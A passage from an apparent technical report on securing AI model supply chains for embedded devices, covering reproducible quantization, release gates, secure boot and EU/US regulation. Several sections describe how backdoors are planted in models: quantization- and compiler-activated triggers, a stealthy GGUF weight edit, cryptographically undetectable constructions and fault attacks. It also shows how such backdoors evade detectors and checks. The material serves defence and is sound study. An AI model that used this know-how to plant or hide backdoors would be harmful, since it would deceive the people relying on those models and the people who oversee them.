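OMS can cover scripts and text files as well as weights. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes using OMS for complete folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. But since version 1.1.0, Sigstore's tool has had an option that weakens the check by ignoring files that are in the folder but not in the manifest. The supplier should leave this option off, because otherwise an attacker could add a new settings file and the check would pass even if the application loaded that file instead of the signed one.

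### Quantized files without a record

Repeating the conversion from the signed weights and comparing the hashes is a better check on a quantized model than a signature from whoever converted it. A dishonest converter can sign a backdoored file just as easily as an honest one can sign a sound file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether outsiders could do this for GGUF, a file format for running language models on personal computers. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a model file. For each, they looked for the source weights, the version of the quantization program, the calibration statistics and a record of the build environment. The calibration statistics come from running the model on sample text and tell the program which weights matter most.

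None of the 198 repositories contained enough information to meet this test, mainly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. In 148 repositories, only the record of version and environment was missing. On 19 model cards, the pages that describe models, publishers named the release of llama.cpp, the quantization program. No publisher listed the compiler, the rounding setting or the type of processor used for the conversion.

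The result of 0 out of 198 reflects what publishers write down. Liu and Tsai estimate that at least three of the 198 files could be re-created to match if a checker guessed the missing settings. They tested this on eight files from a publisher who discloses more than most. The files came from four repositories, each with a mainly 4-bit file and an 8-bit file. Liu and Tsai tried to re-create them on x86, the usual processor type in PCs and servers, and on arm64, which is common in phones and embedded devices.

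| Information used | Matching files on x86 | Matching files on arm64 |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and published inputs | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, plus the recipe and the rounding setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The recipe lists the number format used for each tensor. The label "Q4_K_M" on the 4-bit files refers to a standard mix of formats, but the publisher departed from that mix for three models. A checker can read the actual formats from the finished file. For one model, quantizing with the published labels alone reproduced none of its 23 quantized versions, but adding the recipes reproduced all 23 on x86.

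### A product rounded once or twice

The rounding setting matters because two processors can do the same calculation correctly and get different answers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates

`1.23 × 4.56 - 5.60`

The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds it to 5.61 before subtracting 5.60, it gets 0.01. Many processors also have an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step and rounds only at the end, which gives 0.0088. Replacing the two separate steps with the combined one is called floating-point contraction.

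A quantizer such as the one in llama.cpp divides the weights into blocks. It stores one scale per block and a small whole number per weight, which the runtime multiplies together to approximate the original weight. The quantizer tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. If two scales have nearly equal errors, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and the stored whole numbers may change too.

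Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on both types of processor with the program's default settings. The files differed for every format they tried except one of the four, a simple 8-bit format that involves no search for the best scale. Turning contraction off made the files identical in all four formats. Repeating a conversion with the same program on the same machine always gave the same file.

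Turning it off had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text (lower is better), rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%. This increase is too small to distinguish from no change, although the team tested only one model in one format. A proposal to make this setting the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

The setting did not fix every mismatch. On arm64, two of the 8-bit files each had one tensor with the same values but different bytes, because the two types of processor stored blocks of zeros differently. A 4-bit file failed to match on both types because its older version of llama.cpp had adapted its code to the exact processor of the machine that compiled it. None of the six build configurations the team tried gave a match.

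Calibration was also hard to repeat. The team recalculated one model's statistics from the same sample text, and none of the 186 entries exactly matched the published ones. The differences were typically about 0.006%, but quantizing with the recalculated statistics changed 141 of the file's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore need to keep the statistics and a hash of them, as well as the sample text.

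Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of everything that went into the conversion, including the environment. Others could then repeat the conversion and publish their results in a public log. SLSA provenance has general fields that could hold this information, but it does not require filling them in for a quantized model.

### Tampering that resembles rounding

When the hashes differ, a checker might still try to tell rounding from tampering by the size of the differences between the weights. In Liu and Tsai's comparison of two untampered 4-bit conversions, 0.22% of the weights differed, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. Changing a stored 4-bit number by one step typically moves a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as far.

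The team therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. Among untampered conversions in different environments, the share reached 0.19%, so they set the alarm to trigger above that level. The test detected randomly placed changes once they affected at least 0.2% of the weights, so about two million changes could go unnoticed in a model with 1.1 billion weights in this format.

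An attacker who chooses carefully can make far fewer changes. Liu and Tsai altered only the stored numbers for a single vocabulary entry and kept every change below the 0.1 limit. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, and none of their three statistical tests detected it. A draft attestation standard for AI models allows some error in each layer, and a change like this could stay within that allowance.

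Repeating only a random part of the conversion is also unreliable. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker changed 100 of these blocks, a checker would have to recompute about 810,000 random blocks for a 95% chance of finding a changed one. It is simpler to make the conversion exactly repeatable and redo all of it, particularly for a model as small as the camera's.

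### Backdoors that quantization activates

Even an exact match does not reveal a backdoor that the attacker prepared before quantization. Suppose the quantizer rounds weights to the nearest 0.01, so every weight between 0.115 and 0.125 becomes 0.12. An attacker can train a backdoored model and then adjust each weight within its rounding range until the full-precision model ignores the trigger. Quantization removes these adjustments and restores the backdoor.

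*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) demonstrated an attack on TensorFlow Lite, now LiteRT, in which quantization activates a hidden backdoor. The full-precision model showed no backdoor, but after the standard 8-bit conversion, the backdoor worked almost as well as an ordinary one. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed about the same, so a normal accuracy test of the converted model would not have revealed the backdoor. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) achieved a similar effect by retraining a model to ignore the trigger at full precision and respond to it when quantized.

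*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) repeated the *Qu-ANTI-zation* attack on image classifiers, and the backdoor succeeded more than 90% of the time at 8 bits. Compilation can also activate a backdoor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes models in which the trigger had no effect until an official, unmodified compiler converted them for the target hardware. The trigger then worked every time, while their predictions on clean inputs stayed the same. Four backdoor detectors had found nothing before compilation.

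Re-creating the quantized file does not detect this attack, because the conversion program is clean. Anyone who repeats the conversion from the same weights gets the same backdoored file, with a matching hash. The publisher's signature is also valid if the attacker prepared the weights before the publisher signed them. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes a different attack, in which the attacker leaves the weights alone and manipulates the quantization program. Repeating the conversion with a clean program then gives a different file, which exposes the attack as long as clean conversions of the same weights always produce identical files.

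The supplier therefore has to test the quantized model as well as the checkpoint, but ordinary test images won't reveal a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger. Backdoor detectors may not help either. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five defenses against ordinary backdoors, in ten experiments at each precision. The defenses detected two backdoors at full precision and none at 8 bits, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. Ten experiments is a small sample, but the detectors already performed poorly before quantization.

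Some newer defenses try to remove the backdoor without first detecting it. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) uses task arithmetic, which adds or subtracts the differences between sets of weights. *ReQOR* (2026) examines how quantization changes a language model's internal activity on harmless inputs and repairs those changes, without requiring the defender to know which attack to expect. In the attacks *ReQOR* considers, quantization alone can make a model insert the attacker's content or refuse harmless requests, with no trigger in the input. A defense for language models may not work on a pedestrian detector.

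Changing the rounding method can also help, because the older attacks depend on a particular method. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection* notes that even a minor change in the quantization process can neutralize these attacks. However, Liu and Tsai point out that a defense that rounds weights differently produces a file that no longer matches the standard conversion. The supplier can resolve this conflict by making the defense a recorded, repeatable part of its own conversion.

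These attacks do not always work. Liu and Tsai ran the published code for an attack on GGUF with a small language model and did not get a working backdoor. The camera's supplier also fine-tunes the checkpoint before quantizing it, which may move some weights out of the ranges the attacker chose. Relying on this would be unwise, and fine-tuning does not protect against an intruder who alters the weights afterward.

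### Converting a model for the camera

The GGUF figures do not apply to the camera. Liu and Tsai did not test LiteRT, ExecuTorch or TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for preparing models to run on its processors. They also measured what outsiders could learn from a public repository, whereas the camera's supplier converts the model itself and can record every setting.

It is unclear whether conversion to LiteRT or ExecuTorch produces identical files on different machines. The 8-bit result for GGUF is mildly encouraging, because the camera also uses 8-bit weights. But 8-bit conversion for devices often needs calibration, in which the tool runs the model on sample images to find the range of values in each layer. Small differences in these ranges could change the file.

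TensorRT's converted models are called engines. *Energy-efficient operation of neural operators for virtual sensing* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's documentation separates the repeatability of a finished engine from the choices TensorRT makes while building it. An engine can give the same output for a given input every time, even if rebuilding it would produce a different engine. Repeatability also does not prove that the engine's output matches the original model's.

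The tool's version can also vary between devices. *Memory Bandwidth, Not FLOPs* (2026) used TensorRT 10.4.0 on a workstation graphics card and versions 8.6.2 and 8.5.2.2 on two embedded boards. It also replaced one operation in the model with an equivalent before exporting it. Someone who knew only that the paper used TensorRT could not repeat the conversion.

The camera's supplier can check in an afternoon whether its conversion process is reproducible. An engineer converts the same checkpoint twice on one machine and compares the hashes of the two .pte files, then repeats the conversion on another machine using only the written record. If the hashes differ, comparing the files tensor by tensor will show whether the weights changed or only something like a timestamp.

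| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the checkpoint and settings files | Links the .pte file to the model that the supplier approved |
| Tool versions, compiler and build options | Any of these can change how the tool rounds |
| Type of processor | Honest conversions can differ between types |
| Number format of each tensor | A general label such as "8-bit" can hide exceptions |
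| Calibration images and the resulting ranges, with hashes | Recalculated ranges may not match |
| Changes made to the model for export | Without them, nobody can repeat the conversion |
| Hash of the finished .pte file | Identifies the file that should be in the firmware |

If the weights still differ after the engineer has matched all of these, the supplier can do every conversion on one type of machine with a fixed set of tools. Failing that, it can have a separate service run the conversion and sign a statement of the inputs and output. The carmaker would have to trust that statement, as with a training run.

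## Release gates worked through: a model update for a driver-assistance camera

After conversion, the camera's supplier has a .pte file and signed records about it, and must decide whether those records justify putting the file in cars. The example here is an imaginary update, firmware 5.3, with a newer runtime and a detector fine-tuned on 20,000 extra night images. The update has to pass five gates.

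The gates follow a reference model for DevSecOps, the practice of building security into software development and operations. NIST divides DevSecOps into seven phases (plan, develop, build, test, release, deploy and operate), with control gates between them. The gates can be technical, such as a hash check, or organizational, such as a manager's approval.

NIST's development model needs adapting for a camera. NIST designed it for cloud-based software development and left out the Internet of Things, machine-learning operations and AI-BOMs. It therefore has no phase for converting an AI model, and its deploy phase is meant for installations that staff can monitor and undo.

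| Gate | Evidence | Pass rule | Who may grant an exception, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | Import record for each outside file; dataset record for each delivery of images | Every hash is on the approved list, every record is complete, and a second labeler finds at most 5 errors in 500 images | Head of data, for a missing entry in a record; 14 days, experiments only |
| Build | Build provenance, SBOM, scan results, fuzzing results | The release service built the firmware from a reviewed commit; the SBOM lists the runtime; no flaw that affects the camera scores 7 or more or lacks a score; no saved crash file crashes the runtime | Two security engineers, for one named flaw; 30 days |
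| Model conversion | Conversion record; second conversion on another machine | Both .pte files have the same hash and contain only approved operations | Head of machine learning, for a difference outside the weights, such as a timestamp; until the next conversion |
| Release approval | Results of the earlier gates; test results from a real camera | Every result refers to the files in this firmware; the detector misses no clearly visible pedestrian in 10,000 images; two managers approve | Safety and security managers together, for one named test; 30 days |
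| Installation | Firmware signature; signed update instructions | Both signatures are valid; the hash and camera type match; the instructions have not expired; the version is not below the camera's minimum | Nobody |

The two managers are there because NIST advises using automated controls to support manual release authorization, not replace it. In NIST's model, tools sign evidence in the build phase but only verify it in the deploy phase. The camera's supplier should keep the same separation. If the update server could create attestations as well as check them, an intruder there could supply any missing evidence.

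### An update that passes with an exception

At the build gate, the scanner reports 41 flaws in firmware 5.3. VEX statements record why 40 of them do not affect the camera. The remaining flaw, in a decompression library, scores 7.5 and has no fix yet. An attacker could reach it only through the car's diagnostic connector, so two security engineers grant an exception that specifies the flaw, the firmware hash and an end date 30 days away. The firmware passes the other gates without exceptions.

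Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes rules for such decisions in software, firmware and circuit-board engineering, with AI coding agents particularly in mind. The proposal separates several decisions that companies easily confuse:

- A waiver suspends a rule for a limited purpose and time.
- A concession accepts a known defect in one case.
- A dispensation changes a deadline but not the duty itself.
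- Accepting a residual risk means accepting its consequences, and does not turn a failed test into a pass.
- Deferring a problem leaves it open, so the release cannot go ahead.

The engineers have granted a waiver, so under Koch's rules the gate records the result as "waived" rather than "passed". Some checks cannot be waived, including the one that confirms the evidence belongs to the file in question.

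An exception's end date doesn't remove the flaw from cameras that have already been updated, so the supplier has to decide in advance what happens after 30 days. A sensible rule is that the update server stops offering 5.3 to more cars and the supplier ships a fix. Two different engineers should approve any extension, since repeated renewals would in effect make the exception permanent.

### An update that the gate stops

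Engineers convert a new detector for firmware 5.4, and the test team finds no misses in 10,000 images. To save time on later builds, an engineer converts the same checkpoint again with fewer calibration images. The second conversion also passes its gate, because two machines produce identical files. The pipeline now has valid build provenance, a valid conversion record and a signed test report with a perfect score.

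However, the test report contains the hash of the first .pte file, and the firmware contains the second file. The supplier's gate compares the hashes and stops the release, and no manager can override it. A gate that checked only for a signed, passing report would release 5.4. When the team repeats the tests, the detector misses 11 pedestrians, all at night. The smaller calibration set contained only daylight images, so the ranges computed from it were wrong for dark ones.

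Checking that evidence exists is easy to automate but not enough. Koch lists other ways genuine evidence can fail to count, such as a valid test result that is irrelevant or a signed approval that refers to an earlier version of the rules. Koch would also limit what each source can prove. A unit test cannot prove that a manager approved a release, and listing a component in an SBOM does not prove that it works. Passing results for a requirement do not cancel a failing one, because otherwise an engineer could repeat an unreliable test until it passed.

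Evidence also goes out of date. Koch proposes that each item of evidence should list what it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the affected items. For the camera, new calibration images invalidate the conversion record and the behavioral tests, but not the fuzzing of the runtime. If the list of dependencies may be incomplete, the supplier should err toward repeating more tests.

### One signed verdict

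A carmaker does not want to examine dozens of attestations for every update. The supplier can combine them as follows.

1. A release service collects every attestation that refers to the firmware or to a file used to make it.
2. It checks each signature against a list of who may attest to what. For example, only the test laboratory may attest to a test on a camera.
3. It follows the hashes from record to record: from the dataset list and published checkpoint to the new checkpoint, then to the .pte file, and finally to the firmware.
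4. It applies the pass rules, taking account of any exceptions that are still valid.
5. It signs a verdict containing the firmware hash, the hash of the rules, the result for each requirement, the approvals, and the exceptions with their end dates.
6. Just before signing the firmware, the separate signing service checks that the firmware and rules still match the verdict and that nobody has withdrawn an approval.

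Koch calls such a verdict a gate receipt. The last step is necessary because someone could replace the file between approval and signing, which can be hours or days apart.

The hash of the rules protects against an insider who lowers the required detection rate in the pipeline's settings, because the verdict would then contain an unfamiliar hash. Koch would also freeze the rules once testing begins, so that a team cannot change them to make a failed release pass.

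The carmaker has to trust whoever signs the verdict, as with the summaries that SLSA proposes. Koch acknowledges that compromised sources of authority can still produce false decisions. The carmaker can reduce this risk by asking for the original attestations for a few releases each year and recomputing the verdict itself.

### False alarms, delays and bypassed gates

Gates also stop sound releases. If each of the five gates wrongly stopped 5% of them, independently of the others, about 23% would be stopped at least once. The build gate could wrongly stop a much larger share, since Zhou and colleagues found that 92% of the scanner reports they checked by hand were false alarms. Engineers who see mostly false alarms may start to approve exceptions without reading them.

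Some gates let through releases they should block. Attackers used stolen tokens to approve their own releases in the second LiteLLM compromise, which Arghire reported in October 2026, after the March attack through Trivy. One of the cars in the automotive tests installed firmware despite an incorrect hash. These cases show that gates can be bypassed, but not how often. Koch's software has passed tests on prepared scenarios, but those tests don't show that it reduces defects in real products. Koch proposes a field study that would compare the software with ordinary review on escaped defects, delivery time and reviewers' effort.

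The supplier can collect its own figures. It should record each stopped release, the hours lost, and whether an engineer later found a real problem. It can also submit releases with planted defects. If it plants 20 defects and the gates catch them all, the gates could still be missing up to 14% of similar defects, at 95% confidence.

### What 10,000 test images prove

The same arithmetic applies to the detector. If it fails on a share p of images, the probability that it passes n independent images in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is

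`p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n)`

which is close to 3/n. After no failures in 10,000 images, the supplier can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. One failure raises this limit to 4.7 in 10,000, and five raise it to 10.5. To get the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the supplier would need about 300,000 images without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the test images are an independent, random sample of the conditions the camera will meet. Video frames are usually not independent, since neighboring frames are almost identical. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 10,000 frames in less than six minutes. If the images came from 200 drives, and the detector tended to succeed or fail on a whole drive, the evidence would be closer to 200 tests, and the limit would be 1.5%.

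A good overall result can also hide poor performance in specific conditions. If only 300 of the 10,000 images show rain at night, a perfect score on those 300 shows only that the failure rate in such weather is probably below about 1%. The supplier should therefore set a minimum number of images for each important condition. It should also reserve some images for the final test alone, because if engineers try 20 detectors on the same images and choose the one with no failures, its perfect score may be partly luck.

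The backdoored detector can get the same perfect score on 10 million images as on 10,000 if none of them contains the trigger. Testers can add known triggers, such as the traffic cones from the lane-detection experiment, but the attacker can choose a different one.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding an unknown trigger can be impossible in practice, even with a cleverer search. They give two kinds of backdoor construction for a classifier that a customer pays an outside company to train.

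The first kind uses a digital signature and works on any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks for a valid signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the lowest bits of an image's pixels. Ordinary images have no valid signature there, so the model classifies them as usual. The attacker can use a secret key to add a signature by changing an image slightly, which makes the model give the answer the attacker wants. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and altered models differ.

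This proof covers testers who can run the model but not look inside it. An engineer who examined the .pte file might notice the extra component, although an attacker could build it from ordinary network layers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such a backdoor can survive further training, so fine-tuning might not remove it. The construction is poorly suited to a sticker on a road, because lighting and sensor noise change the lowest bits of each pixel. The attacker would probably have to alter the digital image inside the car.

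The second kind is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers it starts from. If certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish these numbers from random ones. For one type of model, called random Fourier features, the proof relies on the difficulty of a problem related to lattices, which also underlie some modern encryption. For networks with a single hidden layer, it relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy, high-dimensional data.

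These models are much simpler than a pedestrian detector. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the second kind of proof needs a single layer with weights from a known random distribution, a condition that a pretrained model does not meet. Another weakness, which Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, is that in the lattice-based construction an attacker without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the key's owner.

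Later work has removed some of these limits. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed backdoors in deep networks that no one could reliably detect, even with unlimited computing power. Their proof requires a fixed, random first layer and restricts how much later layers can stretch or shrink differences. The backdoor also has a different effect, making two very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

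*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 approach to modern image classifiers. In one test on small photographs, the trigger made a backdoored network classify ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for a clean network. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. A classifier is still simpler than the camera's detector, but the theoretical work is getting closer to the kind of model the camera uses.

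Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot hide the trigger rule this way. A defender with as many labeled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training and learn the same rule. This could help the camera's supplier after an attack, when it has examples, but it may have none beforehand. The proof does not cover backdoors that enter through the weights or the random numbers.

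Another approach is to remove a backdoor without looking for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this in some cases by running the model on random inputs related to the real one and combining the outputs, so that the attacker cannot control them all. The proofs apply when the correct outputs are close to those of certain simple mathematical functions, such as linear ones. We have no reason to think that detecting pedestrians in an image is such a function. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger, and finds that efficient defense is impossible for models complex enough that their computation can be hidden.

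No test result at the release gate can therefore replace trust in whoever trained the model. The supplier can improve its own part of the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training, so the supplier's training service should choose them and include them in its signed statement. The supplier cannot do this for the published checkpoint, which is already trained, so it has to trust the publisher or train a detector from scratch.

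### Checks in the car

Once the supplier has signed firmware 5.3, the camera has to check it on its own. With secure boot, a small program in the chip's permanent memory checks the signature of the bootloader, the program that starts the device. The bootloader then checks the firmware's signature, which also has to cover the .pte file containing the detector model. If the camera keeps the model in a separate, unsigned file, an attacker can replace it and secure boot will still succeed.

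Secure boot does not determine which firmware a car should have. Uptane, an open standard for vehicle updates, divides that decision between two servers. The image repository lists all approved firmware with its hashes, and staff sign the list with keys they can keep offline. The director repository selects the firmware for each car and signs its instructions with an online key. A camera that makes the full check installs firmware only if both repositories give the same hash.

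An intruder who takes over the director therefore cannot make the camera install firmware that the supplier never approved. For very small devices, Uptane also allows a shorter check that verifies only the director's instructions and loses this protection. The supplier should use the full check for a camera connected to the brakes. Uptane's signed lists expire, so if the car has a reliable clock, an attacker who blocks new lists cannot pass off an old one as current forever.

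Old firmware is a separate problem because its signature remains valid. If version 5.2 has a flaw in its model loader, an attacker could reinstall it and exploit the flaw. To prevent this, the camera stores a minimum security version in a counter that can only go up. Firmware 5.3 raises the minimum, and the camera then rejects 5.2.

This makes it harder to recover from a bad update. The camera can keep 5.2 in a second storage area and raise the counter only after 5.3 has started and run correctly for a while. But if drivers report missed pedestrians a month later, the supplier cannot send 5.2 again. It has to combine the old detector with the repaired runtime, give the result a new version number, and take it through all five gates. The supplier should rehearse this process before it is urgent.

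All these checks also depend on the signature algorithm staying secure for as long as the car is in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Whether a particular camera is affected depends on its algorithm. A new design should support a post-quantum signature from the start, because nobody can change a checking program in permanent memory after the camera leaves the factory.

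### After the model has loaded

A signature check at startup shows what is installed on the camera. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out in *VECODI* that this does not guarantee what the device computes afterward. Malware that gets in while the car is running could leave the detector untouched and send false positions to the braking system.

The VECODI system links each result to the computation that produced it. It uses TrustZone-M, a feature of small Arm chips that keeps a protected area separate from ordinary software.

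1. An authorized user sends a signed request with a number that increases each time, so that nobody can reuse an old request.
2. Code in the protected area checks the request, blocks interruptions by other software and starts the model.
3. The model's program reads the sensor directly and computes a result.
4. The protected code signs a proof that identifies the program, the model, the request and the result. The receiver rejects any result without a valid proof.

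The team tested VECODI on a microcontroller board with a small image classifier. Each result took 1,161.76 milliseconds, only 0.83 milliseconds longer than without the protection. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, a camera has 33 milliseconds per frame, so a chip this slow could not sign every result. A car camera would have a faster processor, but VECODI blocks other software during each computation, which might still delay urgent tasks.

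A valid proof does not mean that the result is correct, since a backdoored model would also produce valid proofs. Kiri and colleagues assume that secure boot works, and they exclude physical fault attacks.

Such faults can damage a model after it has passed every signature check. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, loaded parts of four image classifiers into a 4-megabyte memory chip, hit the chip with a single electromagnetic pulse, and read the weights back. They then used a desktop graphics processor to test 352 damaged models with weights stored as 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers or as 8-bit or 4-bit integers.

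The pulse changed about 6% to 7.5% of the bits on average, depending on the format. The accuracy of floating-point models almost always fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, because a few wrong bits can turn a small weight into a number large enough to overwhelm the rest of the calculation. An 8-bit weight always stays between −128 and 127, so wrong bits do less damage. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-bit models after a pulse hit different parts of the network.

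| Model | No fault | First layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| VGG-11 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |

VGG-11 survived damage to its middle layers because one of them is so large that the pulse changed only about 0.6% of its weights. The camera's 8-bit detector would have some of this resistance, but a pulse that hit its first layers would probably still make it useless. The attacker needs to get close to the memory chip and can't use a random pulse to hide one chosen pedestrian.

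Breier and colleagues did not attack a complete device, and their memory chip had no error correction. Ordinary error-correcting memory repairs one wrong bit in each block, so it might not correct damage this dense. The supplier can add a check that runs while the camera is working. In RADAR, an existing defense that Breier and colleagues describe, the device stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights and checks the weights against it. On ResNet-18, RADAR detected 96.1% of attacks, with about 1% more computation and 5.6 kilobytes of extra memory.

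If a checksum fails, the camera can reload the weights from the signed firmware and tell the driver that pedestrian detection is unavailable in the meantime. But checksums on the weights do not cover the program that uses them. Breier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a microcontroller in which a pulse made the processor skip one instruction, and this changed the model's prediction.

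## Legal duties: the EU Cyber Resilience Act and the rules for cars and medical devices

The camera's supplier wrote its own pass rules for firmware 5.3, but the law now sets some of these rules for many embedded products. In the EU, an industrial robot comes under the Cyber Resilience Act, a general cybersecurity law, while a car camera and a medical pump come under rules specific to their industries.

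### Which products the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to a network or another device, even indirectly. It therefore covers a robot on a factory's internal network. The duty to report attacks began on September 11, 2026, and the main duties apply from December 11, 2027.

The act excludes three large groups of products because other EU laws already regulate their security:

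- Cars, vans, trucks, buses and trailers, along with the systems and parts designed for them, where the EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation applies. This excludes the camera.
- Medical devices and laboratory diagnostics that fall under the two medical regulations of 2017. A fitness tracker that is not a medical device stays within the act.
- Aviation products certified under the EU's 2018 aviation safety regulation. A drone without such a certificate would not qualify for this exclusion.

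Article 2 of the Cyber Resilience Act excludes vehicles from the act entirely, including its reporting duties. An introductory passage suggests that they are exempt only from the security requirements and conformity checks, but Article 2 is the binding text.

### What a robot maker has to do

From December 2027, a robot maker may not sell robots with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". A flaw counts as exploitable if an attacker could effectively use it under practical conditions, so neither a severity score below 7 nor an internal waiver is a defense. The camera's supplier released firmware 5.3 with a known flaw that an attacker could reach through the diagnostic connector, and a robot maker that did the same might be breaking the law. The rule applies to each unit, so a robot that has been in the maker's warehouse for six months needs the latest patches before it is sold.

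The maker must also draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format, covering "at the very least the top-level dependencies". It doesn't have to publish the SBOM, but authorities can ask for it. If the robot's software uses ExecuTorch, the runtime is a top-level dependency. XNNPACK, the arithmetic library that ExecuTorch calls, is one level down, so the maker could lawfully leave it out. Doing so would gain the maker little, because the duty to fix vulnerabilities covers every component, whether or not the SBOM lists it. The legal duty also doesn't ensure that the SBOM lists source files an engineer has copied by hand, which SBOM generators can miss.

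The maker must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people expect to use the product. This period must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Factories often keep robots for ten years or more, so five years would usually be too short for them. Buyers must be able to see the month and year support ends. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later.

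Reports go through an online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The act sets deadlines for two kinds of event.

| Report | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
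| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

An incident is severe if, for example, it could lead to malicious code in a product. If malware like the March 2026 version of Trivy copied a robot maker's signing key today, the maker would probably have to report the theft within 24 hours, even if nobody had yet attacked a robot.

The act's reporting duties also cover robots already on the market. Its other duties apply to a robot sold before December 11, 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. The maker of a robot sold in 2024 must therefore report an exploited flaw, but the act doesn't require it to fix the flaw. The EU's new product liability directive can make a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a missing security update, but it applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after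 December 9, 2026, so it doesn't cover this robot.

A company that breaches the main duties or the reporting duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Cars

UN Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to have a certified cybersecurity management system before it can get approval for a new type of vehicle. The carmaker must assess the risks to the vehicle, including those from suppliers. It must also monitor for attacks on cars in use and respond within a reasonable time. All new cars in the EU have had to comply since July 2024. The regulation doesn't require an SBOM. The camera's supplier doesn't hold the approval, so it takes on these duties through its contract with the carmaker.

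UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The carmaker must be able to identify every software version in an approved system, together with data for checking its integrity, such as a hash. Before each update, it must assess and record whether the change affects safety or anything the authorities approved. If a new detector changed the approved performance of the emergency brakes, the carmaker would have to go back to the approval authority before release. It must also protect updates from tampering and make sure a failed update leaves the car in a safe state.

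Neither regulation explains how to develop a safe AI model. ISO/PAS 8800, an ISO specification published in December 2024, fills part of this gap. Developers who follow it treat a dataset much like an engineered part. They specify what the data must contain, collect and label it, verify it against the specification, analyze how its gaps could cause harm, and maintain it after release. For the model, they derive safety requirements from the vehicle's, justify the choice of design, test the result, plan for monitoring on the road, and collect the evidence into an argument that the system is safe enough.

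In the camera example, a dataset specification that required night images for calibration might have prevented the fault in firmware 5.4. But ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a contract requires it, and it mainly covers errors and gaps, not attackers who add poisoned images that meet the specification.

### Medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A networked infusion pump is one example. Since 2023, a company seeking permission to sell such a device has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components, and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale.

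Section 524B requires the company to fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified schedule, and to fix critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. FDA guidance from 2016 suggests that the agency considers a response to an uncontrolled risk prompt if the company tells customers within roughly 30 days and distributes a fix within roughly 60.

A change to an AI model can require a new application to the FDA, which may take months. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the company can foresee. The plan has three parts:

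1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the pump's alarm model on data from more hospitals.
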